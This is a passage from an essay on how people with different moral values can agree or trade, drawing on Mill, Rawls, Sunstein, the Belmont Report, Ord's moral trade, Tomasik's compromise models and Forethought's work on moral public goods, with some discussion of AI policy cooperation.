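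A maximiser might give the usual utilitarian answer that these are all failures to maximise properly, because honesty and loyalty lead to better results. Karnofsky agrees that deceiving donors and abandoning friends would probably be bad by most standards effective altruists might adopt. But he doubts that any argument for this would persuade everyone, and an unpersuaded minority could do great damage. He also points out that spreading a goal can set it back. Even a correct principle could produce worse results when thousands of fallible people tried to follow it.

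A better maximiser would allow for the possibility that her values were wrong, and the same reader thought such uncertainty strongly favours moderation. In the two-arrow example, that depends on how uncertain she is, and an overconfident maximiser will hardly moderate at all. Suppose Hana thinks her own arrow and Joel's are equally likely to point in the right direction. If she goes to either end of the arc, she achieves 1 or 0.5, an average of 0.75. Halfway along, she achieves 0.87 whichever arrow is right, so she should compromise even if Joel has no power to make her. But if she is 90% sure of her own arrow, her best choice is only about five degrees from her original favourite, and moving there raises her average from 0.950 to just 0.954.

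Uncertainty is not always a reason for caution either. As the extinction project showed, averaging over moral theories can let an unlikely theory with enormous stakes decide the result. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a cautious policy, which has a 90% chance of leading to the common-sense utopia, with an ambitious one, which has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of something far worse. They divide their confidence equally among three forms of utilitarianism that differ over whether value has limits. The cautious policy comes out far ahead on one way of putting the three theories on a common scale, far behind on another, and almost level on a third.

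Even when Hana's doubts make her more moderate, they protect Joel only as far as she thinks he might be right. If she is certain that a painting has no value apart from the people who see it, her other doubts give her no reason to keep one that nobody will ever look at.

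## Agreeing on what to do without a shared moral theory

Joel's paintings would be safer if their protection didn't depend on Hana's doubts. She might support a law against destroying old paintings because people enjoy museums, while he supports it because he thinks paintings matter whether or not anyone sees them. Many laws and institutions depend on people agreeing on a rule in this way without sharing a moral theory. Writers on the subject disagree about whether people should seek such agreement on broad principles or on particular decisions.

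### Mill on intermediate principles

John Stuart Mill argued in "Bentham" (1838) that people who disagree about the ultimate moral standard often agree about secondary ends, such as honesty or good health. He thought this was because people are more alike in their nature than in their opinions about it. Mill accepted the principle of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, that happiness is the ultimate end. But he thought happiness was too complex and indefinite for anyone to pursue directly, so people have to pursue it through secondary ends.

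A utilitarian has her own reason to work with secondary principles. Mill warned that people who try to trace each act's effect on happiness usually give most weight to the effects that are easiest to identify, which may not be the largest. He also thought that opponents of utilitarianism mostly treat the same secondary principles as basic. Hana may tell the truth because trust makes people happier, and Joel because he thinks lying is wrong in itself, but either could keep honest accounts for the other's charity.

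Shared secondary principles don't settle what to do when two of them conflict. Mill thought that the truth of utilitarianism matters in practice only in such cases. Suppose Hana and Joel run a clinic and agree that it should prove its results to donors and keep patients' records private. If only the records could prove the results, Hana will weigh the effects of showing them to donors, while Joel may think that the clinic needs the patients' consent whatever the effects.

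Mill gave no evidence of how often people agree on secondary principles. Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a route before diverging, which suggests that people will agree mostly in familiar situations.

### Primary goods and overlapping consensus

The philosopher John Rawls proposed two devices for people who can't agree on a first principle. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their place in it or their values. People who don't know their own aims can still prefer a society that would give them more primary goods, the all-purpose goods that MacAskill adapted for viatopia. Rawls listed rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect.

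With primary goods, people can compare social arrangements without agreeing on what makes a life good. Hana and Joel could judge two tax systems by how much income and opportunity each leaves the poorest, without mentioning paintings. They would still have to weigh income against opportunity, as the city council had to weigh health against liberty. People also don't all want or need these goods equally. A monk may have no use for wealth, and Amartya Sen pointed out that a disabled person may need far more income than other people to do the same things. Rawls later defended the list more narrowly, as what people need in their role as free and equal citizens. This defence is more plausible, but it will persuade only people who already think of citizens this way.

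In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that free people will always hold a variety of reasonable religions and philosophies, so a society can't unite around one of them unless the state imposes it. He hoped for an overlapping consensus, in which each citizen supports the same principles of justice from within her own doctrine. A Christian may support freedom of religion because she thinks forced faith is worthless, a follower of Kant because people should govern their own lives, and a utilitarian because persecution causes misery. Berkey had this model in mind when he proposed his four commitments for effective altruists.

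Rawls contrasted an overlapping consensus with a truce, or modus vivendi. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other only because neither could win, each side had a reason to stop once it became strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people keep supporting the principles even if their own group becomes dominant.

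It is less clear that someone with a totalising account can join such a consensus. Rawls thought a classical utilitarian could, because she might regard the shared principles as the best workable approximation to what utility requires. But that judgement may depend on how powerful she is. Suppose Hana supports equal votes because she thinks any attempt to overrule people like Joel would fail and lead to violence. If she later became able to overrule them safely, she would lose her reason for supporting equal votes, so her support is only a truce. Suppose instead that she supports equal votes because powerful people tend to misjudge what is best for everyone. Gaining power would then give her more reason to support equal votes, so Joel could rely on her more, even though her theory of the good is the same in both cases.

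### Sunstein's three kinds of agreement

Rawls thought that people who disagree about particular questions can often make progress by moving to more abstract ones. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more interested in moving the other way. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) defines an incompletely theorised agreement as one that people reach without agreeing on both a general theory and every step from that theory to a conclusion. He describes three kinds.

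| What people agree on | Example | What they leave unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| An abstract principle | Murder is wrong | Which acts count, such as whether abortion does |
| A mid-level principle | Governments may not discriminate by race | Why equality matters, and whether governments may give preference to disadvantaged groups |
| A particular result and a narrow reason for it | The law should protect an endangered species | Whether the deeper reason is a duty to nature, the stability of ecosystems or the chance of new medicines |

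Sunstein concentrates on agreement about particular results because judges have to decide cases quickly and together. He gives the example of the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others urged them to choose the sentences that would best deter crime, but nobody had evidence linking small differences in punishment to crime rates. The members gave up on both theories and started from the average sentences in past cases, giving specific reasons for any departures.

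Sunstein thinks such agreements have advantages besides speed. Judges who avoid large theories show respect for the deepest commitments of the people in front of them. They rule against the losing side without declaring its whole outlook invalid, so it may win the next case. General theories of subjects like free speech also tend to be too simple, and people often notice what a theory has left out only when they look at the details of a case. But Sunstein thinks courts may directly challenge some commitments, such as those that deny the basic dignity of all human beings.

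Some evidence from American politics suggests that people agree more readily about particulars. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, cites polls in which many features of Obamacare, the 2010 health insurance law, were more popular than the law itself. She suggests that people were reacting more to the party behind the law than to its contents. But people may also like each benefit and dislike paying for all of them, so the polls don't show that voters would have agreed on a complete law without the party label.

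### The Universal Declaration of Human Rights

In 1947, while a United Nations commission was drafting a declaration of human rights, UNESCO asked philosophers, scientists and public figures around the world what such rights were and what justified them. In his introduction to the published replies, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain described a meeting where someone was astonished that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They said they agreed on the rights, provided nobody asked them why.

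Maritain thought that people with opposed theories could reach the same practical conclusions, and that this was enough for a declaration of human rights. He believed that these rights rested on natural law and that the reasons for them mattered, but he didn't expect other people to accept his reasons before agreeing to the list of rights.

On 10 December 1948, the UN General Assembly adopted the declaration by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions. Archival evidence in *Letters to the Contrary*, by the anthropologist Mark Goodale, makes it implausible that the UNESCO survey proved every culture already accepted the declaration's principles, as later writers sometimes claimed. The volume that Maritain introduced contained 30 replies to the survey, but Goodale found 22 more, along with a number of refusals. Morris Ernst, a founder of the American Civil Liberties Union, refused because he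 thought the era of general resolutions about liberty was over. Many on the left regarded human rights as an obsolete eighteenth-century idea, and the American Anthropological Association published a statement doubting that such rights were universal.

Goodale's findings undermine the claim that human rights are common to all cultures, but they weaken Maritain's claim less, because it requires only that people who agreed on a list had different reasons for doing so. A more serious limit is that the declaration wasn't legally binding, so governments could accept it without deciding what they would give up to honour it.

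Maritain expected the disputes to return when people had to decide how the rights should limit one another. He thought liberals, communists and supporters of a cooperative society might write identical lists of rights and then apply them very differently. The history of the binding treaties supports his prediction. Governments did not agree on them until 1966, and they divided the rights between two treaties, one for civil and political rights and the other for economic, social and cultural rights. The United States has ratified only the first.

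### The Belmont Report

The second case is smaller and better documented. In 1974, Congress created a national commission on the ethics of research with human subjects, after newspapers revealed that US government researchers had left hundreds of Black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated for syphilis. The commission's eleven members included five scientists, as well as lawyers and theologians. They had to make recommendations about research on groups such as children and prisoners, and to identify the basic ethical principles behind those recommendations.

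The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked for the commission, noticed that its members agreed about cases far more easily than about reasons. In a passage in the Institute of Medicine's *The Value of Consensus* (1995), he recalls that Catholics justified the recommendations by Catholic principles and humanists by humanist ones. They knew what they were agreeing to, but "they could not agree why they agreed about it".

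However, the commission also published the Belmont Report, which states three ethical principles for research. According to Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher who helped draft it, respect for persons governs informed consent, beneficence governs the weighing of risks and benefits, and justice governs the selection of subjects. According to a National Academies account, the commission's recommendations rested on these principles, which is hard to reconcile with Toulmin's story.

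Albert Jonsen, one of the commissioners, offers a way to reconcile the two accounts in *The Birth of the Belmont Report*, a talk he gave some twenty years later. He says the members "believed, as principalists" but "worked as casuists", meaning they accepted general principles but reached their recommendations by looking closely at particular kinds of case. The report doesn't formally rank the three principles, though Jonsen thinks respect for persons clearly dominates. The report therefore contains mid-level agreement, in Sunstein's sense, as well as agreement about cases. The members could accept the three principles without agreeing on an underlying theory or on exactly what to do when the principles conflicted.

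Jonsen's talk also suggests that the commission's members had more in common than Toulmin's story implies. They studied the work of leading scholars of research ethics and commissioned essays from five ethicists, and Jonsen says the scholars who informed their work unanimously rejected a utilitarian approach. Agreement might have been much harder with a convinced utilitarian who was willing to expose a few subjects to serious risk without their consent to help many future patients. So Belmont is good evidence that Catholics and humanists can agree on cases without agreeing on foundations, but weaker evidence that people can do so whatever their moral theories.

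### Hidden disputes, new cases and old habits

People can hide a dispute by leaving it out of an agreement. Sunstein gives the example of laws that require regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable". Legislators can all vote for such a law because each imagines a different rule, and officials who weren't part of the agreement then have to decide what it means. Suppose Hana and Joel agree that their joint fund should "help the neediest". Joel could fairly complain if Hana spent it on hens, and she could fairly complain if he vetoed them. Neither could have misunderstood an agreement to spend £2,000 on bed nets.

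So the objection is strong against vague principles but much weaker against particular decisions. Silence about reasons does no harm when both people know their reasons differ and neither is relying on the other's. It becomes deceptive if Joel lets Hana think he cares about hens so that she puts more money into the fund.

A specific agreement has the opposite problem. It settles the cases its makers had in mind but may give little help with others. The Belmont commissioners hadn't considered research during epidemics because, as Jonsen admits, they thought epidemics had gone away. When AIDS appeared a few years later, researchers felt pressure to run studies even if that meant compromising individual autonomy somewhat, while desperate patients demanded unproven treatments and claimed a right to take part in trials. In the report, justice had mainly meant protecting poor patients from bearing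 the burdens of research that benefited the better off. Now people asked whether it also meant giving everyone access.

Sunstein proposes reasoning by analogy, comparing the new case with cases on which people already agree. This often narrows a dispute without ending it. He gives the example of an American law that set a thirty-year minimum sentence for using a firearm in connection with a drug deal. A man called Smith had traded his gun for cocaine. Everyone agreed that the law covered a dealer who used his gun as a weapon, but the Supreme Court split over whether Smith's case was similar enough. Most of the judges thought it was, because any gun in the drug trade is dangerous. Justice Antonin Scalia disagreed because Smith hadn't threatened to shoot anyone, and Sunstein sides with him.

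Analogy works better in courts than elsewhere because judges have to accept earlier decisions even when they dislike them. Two donors can change their minds about the last grant. People who want an agreement to last may therefore need somebody to interpret it. The Belmont commissioners recommended an Ethical Advisory Board to do this, but when Jonsen spoke, all that remained of it was a line in the federal regulations that people ignored. He thought review committees applied the report's principles too mechanically, and that the report had given people the impression that matters were settled.

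The remaining objection is that such agreements favour existing arrangements. For example, if past judges had punished some defendants too harshly out of prejudice, the Sentencing Commission's average of their sentences would carry that prejudice forward. The order in which questions come up can also affect which agreement people reach.

| Commissioner | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
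|---|---|---|---|
| Catholic | A | B | C |
| Humanist | B | C | A |
| Scientist | C | A | B |

A group can have a majority that prefers A to B, a majority that prefers B to C, and a majority that prefers C to A. If its members compare A with B first and then compare the winner with C, they adopt C. If they start with B and C and then compare the winner with A, they adopt A. Sunstein acknowledges that following precedent would stop the group from cycling among the options, but would also make the outcome depend more on which case happened to arise first.

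He denies that reasoning from past decisions always protects the status quo, because the result depends on which decisions one starts from. After the Supreme Court ruled against racial segregation in schools in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), courts used analogies with that case to strike down segregation elsewhere and then to reject much discrimination against women. Analogy spread the reform, but *Brown* itself departed from precedent by overturning the reasoning of an 1896 ruling that had allowed "separate but equal" facilities.

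Berg considers whether only a theory of equality could justify the change. She suggests that people might have managed with less, since experience had shown that separate facilities were never equal. But she accepts that some questions can't be answered without more theory, and that people who refuse to supply it must leave those questions open. Sunstein also leaves room for theory, since his case for modesty is mainly about judges. He has no objection to citizens and politicians using large moral ideas, and he notes that such ideas played a part in the American Civil War and the women's movement. Somebody who wants to end an injustice that most people accept may need to challenge their principles, and can't expect to start from agreement.

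### A proposal for AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply Sunstein's idea to people who work on AI policy. Some concentrated on harms AI was already causing, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and others on long-term dangers of much more capable systems. Stix and Maas think the division was partly exaggerated and that the two groups could work together even if they disagreed deeply. They recommend an incompletely theorised agreement when a disagreement looks unlikely to end soon and a shared practical problem is urgent.

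They suggest four areas for cooperation: how researchers publish work that others might misuse, military uses of AI, protection against AI-generated disinformation, and limits on tools that let authorities or companies manipulate people. On the last, one group might worry about companies that steer customers' choices today, and the other about a future government that uses AI to fix its own values permanently. Both could support a law requiring companies to disclose how such tools work.

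Stix and Maas support their case for unity by comparing earlier debates about technology. In 2003, the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley quarrelled publicly and left people with a caricature of the field. Stix and Maas think the researchers lost a chance to shape policy as a result. In contrast, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missiles kept to a few concrete goals, built links with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty. These cases make the argument plausible, but three or so examples can't show how much unity contributed, since the treaty also needed two willing governments.

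Stix and Maas acknowledge that an agreement may break down without warning because the partners haven't worked out where their reasons diverge. They might both support a review of dangerous research, for instance, and then disagree about a new system that seems harmless today but brings far more capable ones closer. Agreeing too soon may also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to a better policy. The worst result would be agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which would end debate about principles without committing anyone to act. They therefore recommend agreeing on something as specific as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

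That is good advice, though it makes agreement harder. Each test needs a standard, and people who mainly fear discrimination may want to spend the budget on different tests from people who fear a catastrophe. The two groups may then need an explicit bargain as well as a shared conclusion.

### Coexistence without convergence

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go further than Sunstein in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, but they write in a personal capacity. They criticise AI researchers for assuming that rational people would converge on one set of values given enough time and information. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence and propose doing without it, much as mathematicians get a different geometry by changing Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. The quilt image comes from the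 philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing many different pieces together.

On their account, conventions and institutions hold a diverse society together. Drivers with nothing else in common obey the same traffic laws, and members of opposing parties follow the rules of a legislature. People may follow these rules because they think they are legitimate, because the state forces them to, because it suits them, or out of habit. A society can therefore keep working while many of its members privately disagree with its rules.

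Leibo and colleagues conclude that AI systems should have more information about the setting they are in, that communities should adapt systems to their own norms, and that systems should keep learning as norms change. They also want to spread decisions about acceptable behaviour among users, developers, companies and regulators. A joke that suits an assistant for comedy writers would be out of place in technical support, even if both assistants use the same model. A single standard for every setting would have to be bland enough for the strictest of them. Communities would still have to respect wider limits, and Leibo and colleagues accept that people may need shared rules against extreme acts such as war crimes. But they regard such rules as human inventions that protect coexistence, and they give no general method for deciding how much a community may vary.

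Their evidence that disagreement persists is convincing, but it doesn't refute the axiom, which concerns what people would think under ideal conditions, and they don't claim it does. They say that convergence is a matter for study and that nobody should plan on it, which is sensible advice for anyone who has to act before philosophers agree. They are less convincing when they extend this advice to matters of fact, arguing that standards of evidence also vary between cultures. Hana and Joel can fund bed nets without sharing the same values, but they need some shared way of finding out whether nets prevent malaria. If they trusted different kinds of evidence, they would at least need an evaluator they both trusted.

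Conventions keep the peace on bad terms as well as good ones. Leibo and colleagues mention that federal power enforced desegregation after *Brown*, but state power had enforced segregation before it. To say which set of rules was worth keeping, people need some judgement about justice, even if only a partial one.

Rawls would have called much of this coexistence a truce, because people who obey a rule out of fear or self-interest may stop when power shifts. Leibo and colleagues' answer is to spread power across many centres so that no person, company or AI system can dominate the rest, which they think is more practical than trying to remove the desire for power from each of them. A group that can't hope to dominate has a lasting reason to compromise. But the arrangement has to prevent anyone from becoming dominant, because it gives those who do little reason to hold back. If Hana gained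 that much power, Joel would have to hope that she had some other reason to value the rules.

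## Trade and compromise between people with different values

People with different theories can agree on an act only if they all want it, and often they want different things. Hana wants Joel to give up factory-farmed chicken, but he sees no moral reason to. Joel wants Hana to help pay to restore a chapel ceiling, but she thinks the money would do more good elsewhere. They can still make a deal in which he gives up the chicken and she pays towards the ceiling.

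Precise values help Hana and Joel bargain. If Hana believes only that less animal suffering is better, she will welcome Joel's offer but won't know whether a year without chicken is worth £50 to her or £500. If she has some idea of how preventing a hen's suffering compares with the other things her money could do, she can name a price. So a fuller account of the good may make it easier for two people to bargain, even if it makes it harder for them to agree on principles.

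### Moral trade

The philosopher Toby Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, describes two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian because animals suffer on modern farms, and she gives about $100 a year to the poor. Paul gives 10% of his income to people in poor countries and thinks animals don't matter morally. They agree that he will stop eating meat and she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty. Paul finds the diet slightly inconvenient, but in return the poor get several hundred dollars a year. Victoria cares less about poverty than about animals, but for a modest sum she roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering. The trade would be a bad deal for selfish people, as the blogger jefftk (2014) says of a similar swap in *Counterfactual Trust*, because one would lose money and the other would lose meat.

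Ord defines moral trade as trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. It is pure if both sides think the result is morally better, and mixed if only one does, as when a vegetarian pays a stranger to give up meat. Two charities that swap a car for a website aren't engaged in moral trade, because they could make the same swap even if they had the same moral views.

Even people on opposite sides of an issue can trade. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that defends gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that campaigns for gun control. If the gifts would cancel out, both would rather send the $2,000 to Oxfam. The deal can be worthwhile even if the gifts wouldn't cancel exactly. If each donor thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each regards the two gifts together as worth $500 to their own side. Each should still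 make the deal if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good at Oxfam as in their campaign.

People have tried this in politics. In 2000 and 2004, websites helped American voters swap votes. In 2000, for example, a supporter of Ralph Nader in a closely fought state would vote for Al Gore, while a Gore supporter in a safe state voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later held that the First Amendment protects such swaps. In 2012 a site called Repledge planned to match Republican donations against Democratic ones and send both to charity, but it closed before making any trades, apparently because of unresolved questions about election law.

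In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik (2013) suggests several reasons why such schemes are rare. Each side may overrate its own campaigners, or refuse to admit that the other side's are better. Opposed organisations also do work that doesn't cancel out. Planned Parenthood, for instance, provides medical services as well as lobbying for abortion rights. And some people give to a political cause to show which side they are on, and a gift to Oxfam wouldn't show that.

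### Trust and baselines

Victoria can't watch everything Paul eats. Ord calls this a problem of factual trust, and it has familiar solutions. Friends can take each other's word, donors can show receipts, and strangers can each leave a deposit that they lose if they break the deal.

Ord thinks a problem he calls counterfactual trust is harder to solve. Victoria is paying Paul to change his behaviour, so she gets nothing for her money if he would have become a vegetarian anyway. Even Paul may not know whether he would have. Shoppers seldom have this worry, because a greengrocer wouldn't have given them the vegetables for free. A contract doesn't help, since no court can check what would have happened without it. Ord recommends short deals between people who trust each other's honest judgement.

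Doubt about the baseline usually lowers the most a buyer should pay rather than ruling out a deal. If a year of Paul's vegetarianism is worth $500 to Victoria, and she thinks there is a 40% chance that he would have given up meat anyway, she should pay up to $300. The problem is worse when people can change the baseline on purpose. A man who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. Ord accepts that this could destroy much of the value of moral trade in some areas, but he expects people to stop making offers once they believe the offers do more harm than good. That is a reasonable expectation for a single large buyer, but thousands of small buyers might each have too little effect to notice the harm.

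Whether Hana makes a good trading partner also depends on her theory of what people ought to do. Suppose Joel has already kept his side of a deal, and she could keep the money she owes him without anyone finding out. As Ord points out, most forms of consequentialism imply that she should break the deal if the money could do more good elsewhere. Someone who thinks breaking a promise is wrong in itself would pay. Hana could therefore rank every outcome precisely and still be reliable, as long as she didn't break promises to bring about better outcomes.

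A moral trade is also guaranteed to be an improvement only by the values of those who make it, and other people may think it makes the world worse. Ord doubts that such harms would outweigh the benefits if people of every moral view took part, since many trades would also please outsiders. But some of those with the most at stake, such as hens, can't take part. A hen owns nothing, so a trade reflects her interests only if someone like Victoria is willing to give something up to protect them.

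### A split or a coin toss

Sometimes two people want control of the same resources. Suppose Hana and Joel jointly run a foundation with ten units of money to spend on animals and art. Hana gives animals twice the weight of art, and Joel does the reverse. They can divide the money evenly, or toss a coin and let the winner decide how to spend all of it.

If value is linear, so that every unit does as much good as the last, an even split gives Hana 5 × 2 from animals and 5 × 1 from art, a total of 15. If they toss a coin, the winner puts all ten units into their own favourite and gets 20, while the loser gets 10. Each therefore averages 15 from the toss too, so neither has a reason to prefer the split to the toss.

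Now suppose the first units a cause receives do the most good, so that the good done grows with the square root of the money. An even split gives each person a score of 2√5 + √5, or about 6.71. The winner of a coin toss would maximise their own score by putting eight units into their favourite cause and two into the other.

| How value grows with money | Even split, for each | Winner of the toss | Loser of the toss | Average from the toss |
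|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 15 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Square root | 6.71 | 7.07 | 5.66 | 6.36 |

With square roots, both people prefer the split, but it is only about 5% better than the coin toss, because whoever wins the toss still spends something on the other person's cause.

Tomasik illustrates the same contrast with a graph. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if that means removing most wildlife habitat. Each side has an even chance of winning complete control, which it values at 100, so fighting is worth 50 to each. The ecologists care more about large animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so the two sides might agree to remove the 60% of suffering animals that the ecologists would miss least. This could be worth about 60 to each side. On a graph with one side's value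 on each axis, such compromises form a curve that lies beyond the straight line joining the two total victories. The possible splits in the square-root example also form such a curve, while those in the linear example all lie on the straight line.

A compromise has to give each side at least what it could expect from fighting, so the stronger side gets more. Suppose the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning. Tomasik uses a rule from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. On his example curve, the ecologists get about 88 instead of 80, and the welfarists 34 instead of 20. He admits that this is a form of "might makes right" but sees no way around it. The sides also have to roughly agree on their chances of winning. If each were 70% sure of victory, each would demand at least 70, and a compromise worth 60 to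 each would fail.

Some people would rather gamble on getting all the resources than split them. Tomasik imagines someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size. Half of the available matter would give her a quarter of the possible value, while an even chance of getting all of it would give her half in expectation. He thinks such values are rare.

A coin toss can also make a deal possible. In a case from Ord, two people plan to spend a Sunday afternoon on separate projects, though they would achieve more by working together on one. Suppose working alone is worth 10 to each, and working together is worth 20 to the person whose project they choose and 8 to the other. Neither will agree to just help with the other's project. But tossing a coin to choose the project is worth 14 to each, so both should accept. They could also choose a project without a toss if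 the person whose project they chose moved some of their charitable giving to the other's favourite cause.

### What maximisers can exchange

People who always want more of the same thing can still have reason to compromise if they want different resources. The linear example doesn't show this because it has only one resource. Tomasik imagines one group that wants to make as many paperclips as possible, and so needs planets for their iron and carbon, and another that wants stars to power simulations of happy lives.

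Suppose there are ten planets and ten stars. The paperclip makers get 3 units of value from each planet they control and 1 from each star, and the other group gets the reverse. An even chance of controlling everything is worth 20 to each group, and so is an even split of both resources. But if the paperclip makers take all the planets and the other group takes all the stars, each gets 30, so both gain 50% by trading even though their values are linear.

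In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe other differences that make trade possible. Some people care more than others about what happens soon, what happens nearby, or avoiding risk. People who wanted a common-sense utopia could have our galaxy while total utilitarians took all the others, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. Two groups might also share what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a hybrid good. If one valued bliss and the other wisdom, they could create a society of people who were both blissful and wise.

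Values that look similar can be harder to combine than values that look very different. Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, and no act of worship honours both. Either of them could probably trade more easily with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "narcissism of small differences". They expect small gains from trade when each side has linear values, cares equally about all times and places, and has its own very specific idea of how best to use every resource.

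Separation also requires each side to tolerate what the other does with its share. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* contrasts people who want the future to stay recognisably human with people who hope for successors very different from us. They could divide the galaxies if each side merely found the other's future empty. But if one side thought the other's future was full of suffering, it would object however far away that future was.

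### The altruists' dilemma

Hana and Joel may also share a cause that neither puts first. Suppose each has one grant to give. Each can fund a favourite cause, worth 3 to the giver and nothing to the other, or bed nets, worth 2 to each of them.

| | Joel funds his own cause | Joel funds nets |
|---|---|---|
| **Hana funds her own cause** | Hana 3, Joel 3 | Hana 5, Joel 2 |
| **Hana funds nets** | Hana 2, Joel 5 | Hana 4, Joel 4 |

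Whatever Joel does, Hana gets one more unit by funding her own cause, and the same is true for Joel. If they decide separately, they get 3 each, though both would prefer 4 each. Although neither of them is selfish, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by not cooperating but both do worse if neither cooperates.

Donors can fall into this dilemma by looking for causes that other people neglect. Many moral views favour slowing climate change, so a donor may leave that to others and fund a cause that matters to her but to few other people. This makes sense if she can't affect what others give. But if everyone reasons this way, the causes with the widest support get too little money.

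How often this matters depends on how much better people think their own causes are than the shared one. Two donors both gain from cooperating only if each values the shared cause more than half as much as their own. With ten donors, the threshold falls to a tenth. Someone who thinks her own cause is a hundred times better than any shared one gains only if more than a hundred donors, including her, take part.

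A binding agreement would solve Hana and Joel's problem. If they give every year, they may not need one, because either can stop funding nets when the other does. Tomasik cites tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which programs played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. The successful programs started by cooperating and then responded in kind to the other player's moves.

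In *Doing Our “Best”?*, the philosopher Max Khan Hayward describes a related problem he calls the "Altruist's Dilemma", which arises even among people who agree completely about what is good. In one example, Henry, a new graduate, wants to work for political reform. An organisation modelled on those in effective altruism tells him that reform would need many people and that too few will join, so he would do more good by earning money and giving it away. Henry then realises that many talented graduates have followed the same advice, and together they could probably have achieved the reform.

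Hayward illustrates the difficulty with a game. Two people produce 20 units of good if both choose the better option, 10 if both choose the worse one, and nothing if they choose differently. Unlike Hana and Joel, neither could gain by abandoning the better option while the other stuck to it, but each has reason to choose it only if the other will. If Henry thinks the other player is equally likely to choose either, he picks the better option, because its expected value is 10 and the worse one's is 5. But political reform needs many more people. If it takes 80 out of 100 graduates, and Henry treats each of the others as equally likely to join or not, the chance that enough of them join is about one in a billion. He therefore chooses charity, and so does everyone else who reasons as he does.

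Hayward concludes that utilitarians have two kinds of moral reason. Act-utilitarian reasons are reasons to do whatever is best given what other people will probably do, while team reasons are reasons to play one's part in the best thing the group can do together. Neither kind always leads to the best result. For example, someone who follows team reasons and works for reform when nobody else does wastes her effort. Hayward therefore recommends laws and habits, such as the solidarity that trade unions encourage, that make people reliable enough for both kinds of reason to favour cooperation.

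Hayward shows that people who each do their individual best can fail to do the best they could together. But his argument for a second kind of reason depends on people being unable to make conditional promises. If Henry's friends were offered a pledge that took effect only once 80 of them had signed, each would have an ordinary act-utilitarian reason to sign it and then keep it. Hana and Joel would need more than a pledge, because each would still do better by their own values if they broke it once the other had kept it.

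### Moral public goods

With enough people, even a weak shared concern can support a large joint project. Suppose 1,000 people have one unit of money each, and each values a unit given to some cause at 0.01 of a unit kept. Anyone who gives alone loses 1 and gains 0.01, so nobody gives. But if all 1,000 agree to give, each loses 1 and gains 1,000 × 0.01, or 10. At that valuation, the agreement benefits every member of any group larger than 100.

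A public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they help pay for it. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls something a "moral public good" when many people want it to exist for moral reasons but none wants it enough to pay for it alone. The economist Milton Friedman described the same pattern earlier.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the idea to a distant future in which a million people own a galaxy each. They can fill their galaxies with flourishing lives, which everyone values, or with simulations of themselves, which each owner values a thousand times more but nobody else values. If they act separately, they all choose simulations, but if they agree to choose flourishing lives, each gets a million galaxies of something worth a thousandth as much to them, and so ends up a thousand times better off by their own values. Hybrid goods benefit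 people with linear values much less. If two people own a galaxy each, at best they can make both galaxies nearly perfect for both of them, which only doubles what each could have had alone.

A directional account that gives a shared good very little weight can therefore achieve a lot if enough people accept it and can hold one another to an agreement. Holding people to an agreement is hard because each person gains by not giving. If the other 999 people in the first example give, the last one gets 9.99 from their gifts and keeps her own unit, for a total of 10.99 instead of the 10 she would get by giving too. Governments deal with this by taxing everyone, but that also taxes people who don't value the good.

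Forethought had hoped that voluntary contracts would do better, but became sceptical. If a contract takes effect only when everybody signs, one careless or eccentric person can block it. If it needs only 90% of people to sign, each person can decline and hope that enough others will sign. In a model with the same 1,000 people, in which everyone decides once and at the same time, the contract succeeds only about a third of the time, even though each signer would get 9 units of value in return for 1. In another case, 100 million people would each get $900 worth of value for $1, and the chance of success is 0.001%. The model may underestimate the chance of success when people can see who has already signed, and Forethought spent less time on arrangements with several rounds.

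The paper also describes cooperation between people who can't communicate. Some philosophers think people should choose the act that gives the best evidence of a good outcome, even if it doesn't cause the outcome. If the universe contains huge numbers of people who reason as Hana does, her decision to fund a shared good is evidence that they will fund it too. She can't expect to free-ride on them, because keeping her money would be evidence that they are keeping theirs. Such cooperation could produce enormous gains, but only for people who accept this theory of choice and believe that many others reason as they do.

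These large gains also depend on linear values. If Joel gives a tenth of his income to good causes regardless of how much good it does, an agreement that multiplies the effect of each pound won't make him give more. Forethought thinks most people are like this today, since they seldom give more when they learn that a charity is unusually effective. The very rich don't seem much different. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth and give away about $50 billion.

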